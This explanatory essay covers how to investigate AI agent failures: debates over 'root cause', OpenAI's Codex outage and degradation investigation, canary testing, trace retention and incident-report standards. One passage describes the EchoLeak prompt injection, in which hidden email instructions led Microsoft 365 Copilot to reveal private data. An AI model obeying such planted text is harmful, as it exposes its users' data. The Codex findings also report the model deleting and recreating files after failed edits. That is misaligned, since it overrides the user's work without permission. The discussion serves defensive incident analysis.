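Some safety researchers think the term "root cause", a heading in many postmortems, is a mistake. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that hospitals, power stations and similar systems have so many defences that a disaster happens only when several small faults combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" and thinks people do it because they need something specific to blame.

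The engineer John Allspaw brought this argument to people who run websites in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012). Allspaw criticises the Five Whys, a popular method in which investigators ask why the failure happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. Each answer leads to one earlier cause, so the method produces a single chain and leaves out other conditions that the failure also required. In a later essay for O'Reilly, Allspaw recommends asking "how" instead, because the answers describe the conditions that made the failure possible.

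OpenAI's account of an outage on 2 June 2026 fits this view, although it uses the heading "Root Cause". According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change made an internal service connect repeatedly to a system that several products shared, which used up capacity. Codex depended on another system to check whether customers had exceeded their usage limits. When that system stopped working properly, Codex treated customers as over the limit and rejected their requests. Codex customers would not have received those errors if any one of the configuration change, the shared system or the bad handling of a failed check had been absent.

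The errors could also have misled an operator whose agent used the service. They carried the standard web code for "too many requests", so the operator might have looked for a fault in the agent's retry settings.

The main reply to Cook and Allspaw is that somebody still has to decide what to revert and what to fix. A reader of Allspaw's post objected that the advice was abstract and mostly about what to avoid, and asked what a real company should do instead. Google's workbook describes finding the root causes and the trigger as one of the most important reasons to write a postmortem. On 2 June OpenAI disabled the new configuration, redirected traffic and gave Codex a temporary workaround, which ended the false rejections after about 50 minutes. It chose these steps to restore service and didn't have to decide which condition was the real cause.

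The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, which reproduces a sample from Google's book, lists two "Root Causes" for an invented outage of a Shakespeare search service, a surge in searches and a fault that wasted computing resources whenever a search failed. *Incidents*, a study of one company's outages, sorts them by trigger because most had several root causes, which the trigger may only have exposed.

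Cook's argument is a good reason not to stop at the first cause, but it fits agents less well than hospitals. A refund agent may have few defences, so one bad prompt line can raise its failure rate without any other fault. A contributing condition also isn't always necessary for the failure. In the earlier example with 5,000 tokens to spare, either of two changes was enough to make the prompt too long.

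As Cook and Allspaw argue, naming one cause is a choice, but the shop can make it for a stated purpose. To stop the failures tonight, it needs to find the change it can undo fastest. To prevent the next incident, it should look for the old fault that other changes could also expose, such as the harness's silent 2,000-character limit. Cook also warns that repairs tend to make a system more complicated, which creates new ways to fail. For example, a shop that adds a line to its system prompt after every incident will eventually have a long prompt whose lines interact.

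### OpenAI's Codex investigation

In autumn 2025, more and more users complained that Codex had got worse around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use or its main product statistics. It announced an investigation anyway and published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

The engineers began by reducing what could differ between users. They removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn code on for only some users, and started removing another 80. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, so two people with the same version of Codex may be running different software. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the setup that the public used. This helps because staff on a different build can miss a bug, as many at Anthropic later did with Claude Code.

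OpenAI then improved Codex's feedback command so engineers could trace a complaint to the conversation and the exact hardware that processed it. They began sorting over 100 reports a day. A separate team worked full-time from Monday to Friday, thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

| What OpenAI examined | What it found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hardware | Slightly worse performance on some older machines | Removed the machines |
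| Compaction | Worse performance after each compaction, and a growing share of sessions that used it | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again | Planned limits on risky edits |
| Time limits | The model sometimes retried slow tasks with longer and longer limits | Left to future models |
| Choice of tokens | A bug made some answers change language in mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix |
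| Codex versions from 0.40 onwards | No decline, and about 10% fewer tokens from version 0.45 | Cleared |
| Two months of prompt changes | No decline | Cleared |
| Web search | No decline | Cleared |
| The interface between Codex and the model | Over 100 code changes reviewed; two extra line breaks around the list of tools | Cleared |

OpenAI found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of these smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour. New features such as compaction had encouraged some of those shifts.

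Usage had also changed. More people were using Codex, and more often. Turns and tokens per session stayed about the same, but users were connecting more MCP tools. Extra tools can make an agent's job harder, as in the experiments with changed tool lists. A programmer who added several tools in September could therefore have seen Codex get worse even if every version was equally good.

To separate the two effects, OpenAI could have tested the September and October versions of Codex, each with typical setups from both months. Its report doesn't describe such a test, but it does recommend simple setups and short conversations, based on other tests.

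The evidence for the individual findings varies in strength. OpenAI's direct tests of each type of hardware are better evidence than looking for links between hardware and how many users came back each hour, because older machines may also serve different customers or run at busier times. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it used to test the components it cleared, or how small a decline those tests could have detected. Testing possible causes one at a time could also miss a prompt change that did harm only after several compactions.

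The list of causes that have been ruled out is still useful. In its troubleshooting advice, Google encourages engineers to publish negative results so that others don't have to repeat the tests.

### A bug the investigation missed

A developer later found a serious Codex bug that OpenAI's report doesn't mention. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure released on 1 October 2025 deleted some of the settings that tell programs where to find shared code libraries. When Codex started a program that relied on these settings, it often fell back on a much slower library without giving an error. In one test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.24 seconds without it. The developer reported the bug in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

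OpenAI had tested every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first one with the bug. The tests probably missed it because it affected only computers with certain scientific or custom software. The deletion also happened before most of Codex's logging started, so the logs contained no warning. The bug may have caused some of the reports about slow tasks and growing time limits, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

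The bug can't explain complaints from September, because it didn't exist yet. It is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion about users as a whole. But for a small group of users, Codex had one large problem with one cause, which a search for a general decline was unlikely to find. This is another reason to examine groups of similar cases separately.

### Preparing for the next incident

Much of what made these investigations hard was missing information, which an operator can start collecting before anything goes wrong.

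| Practice | Question it helps to answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log every component's version with each run | What was different when the failures began? | Engineering time |
| Keep old configurations runnable | Would the old agent have failed too? | Maintaining old tools and data |
| Stagger changes | Which of several changes was responsible? | Slower releases |
| Hold back a comparison group | Did the agent get worse, or did the requests get harder? | Some customers wait for improvements |
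| Link complaints to traces | Which failures do the tests miss? | Staff time and loss of privacy |

**Version records.** Besides each component's version, the log should include feature flags and the tools that a user has connected. This takes little storage.

The shop can save every part of an old configuration except a rented model. Before the provider retires the model, the shop can run that configuration one last time on a large set of saved requests and keep the full traces. It can then compare later versions with those results, but it can no longer try the old model with a new prompt.

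**Staggered changes.** Google releases new versions to a small share of users first and compares the results with those of other users, a practice it calls a canary release. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires canary releases for both code and configuration changes, except in emergencies.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. If the old version never fails, the overall error rate is 1%, which is easy to overlook, so the operator has to track each version separately.

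Suppose the shop gives 5% of its customers a version that fails on 20% of requests, while the old one fails on 8%. With the same error risks as before, the shop needs about 100 requests to the new version and 1,900 to the old one to detect the difference. The new version causes about 12 extra failures in that time, compared with 240 if the shop had given it to everyone. Smaller regressions are much harder to detect this way, and a rise from 8% to 9% would take about 147,000 requests in total.

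Google strongly advises testing only one canary at a time. If the shop handles 500 requests a day, each canary takes about four days, so releasing the model, the tool format and the prompt line separately would take 12 days. The new model would probably pass, because by itself it adds only one percentage point to the failure rate. The new format would then raise the rate from 9% to 20% among the 5% of customers who received it, and the shop would stop there. It would know which release to undo, but it would need another test to discover that the model was involved.

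**Comparison groups.** Google considers it risky to compare an agent before and after a release, because many other things change over time. A canary release avoids this by running the old and new versions at the same time on different groups of customers, so a sale affects both groups equally. The shop can continue the comparison by keeping 5% of its customers on the old configuration for a few months after a release. If failures rise in both groups, the cause is probably something they share, such as harder requests or a change in the order records.

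The comparison has two weaknesses. If the held-back group uses the old model, a serving fault that affects only the new model will look like a problem with the new model itself. The groups also share the shop's records, so errors the new agent leaves there can make the old agent fail too and shrink the gap between the groups. Keeping each customer in the same group reduces this problem.

Google also describes sending a copy of each live request to the new version and throwing away its replies. This protects customers, but it works poorly for conversations, because the customer's second message responds to what the old agent wrote.

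### Linking complaints to traces

Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to test, but they don't measure how common those failures are. Most customers never complain, and a news story can produce a wave of reports without any change in the agent. Investigators should compare the traces behind the complaints with a random sample from the same week. If one type of server handled 10% of all runs but 30% of the runs that led to complaints, they should test that type of server.

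Engineers sometimes need users' help to link a complaint to the session where the problem occurred. In a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one reply asked people with complaints about Codex to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send that session's ID with a description. But a fault that depends on a long history won't appear in a new chat, as with the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour without activity, so users should also send the original session's ID.

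Reading traces also means reading customers' messages, addresses and payment details. Limited access to conversations slowed Anthropic's engineers during the serving faults of 2025. Google's postmortems, including internal ones, leave out anything that could identify a user.

Companies also delete traces after a time. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days and had agreed to store nothing for some business customers. If the refund shop deletes its traces after 30 days and notices a slow decline after 40, it has no traces from before the decline to compare. It could keep version records, tool names and outcomes for longer than the conversation text. These would show when the failure rate changed and which configuration was in use, but not what the agent read or wrote.

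Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does risky work, such as making purchases.

### What an AI incident report should contain

Outsiders usually have much less evidence than the company that runs the agent. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include traces. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. These two failures could need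 different fixes.

The researchers sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the researchers stress that the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind. In the coat case, the 2,000-character limit is a system factor, the longer order record is a contextual factor, and approving a refund without a purchase date is a cognitive error.

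They divide the evidence between what every report should include and what companies should keep for investigators:

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and harness, with times |
| System | Exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature and random seed | Change logs, training details and test results |
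| Tools | Name, version, abilities and instructions | Each call and result, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

For serious incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same version of the system so they can try to reproduce the failure.

These proposals would make it much easier to see what happened in a failed run. They would help less in finding which change was responsible, because the report itself describes only the configuration that failed. An investigator would have to request the change logs to learn what was different before. It would help if the report also included the last configuration that worked, along with each configuration's failure rate and number of runs.

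The researchers expect privacy law, confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about liability to discourage companies from sharing this much. Regulators can make them do so, and the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for a "root cause analysis", but the researchers point out that the EU had not explained how to do one or what evidence it needs.
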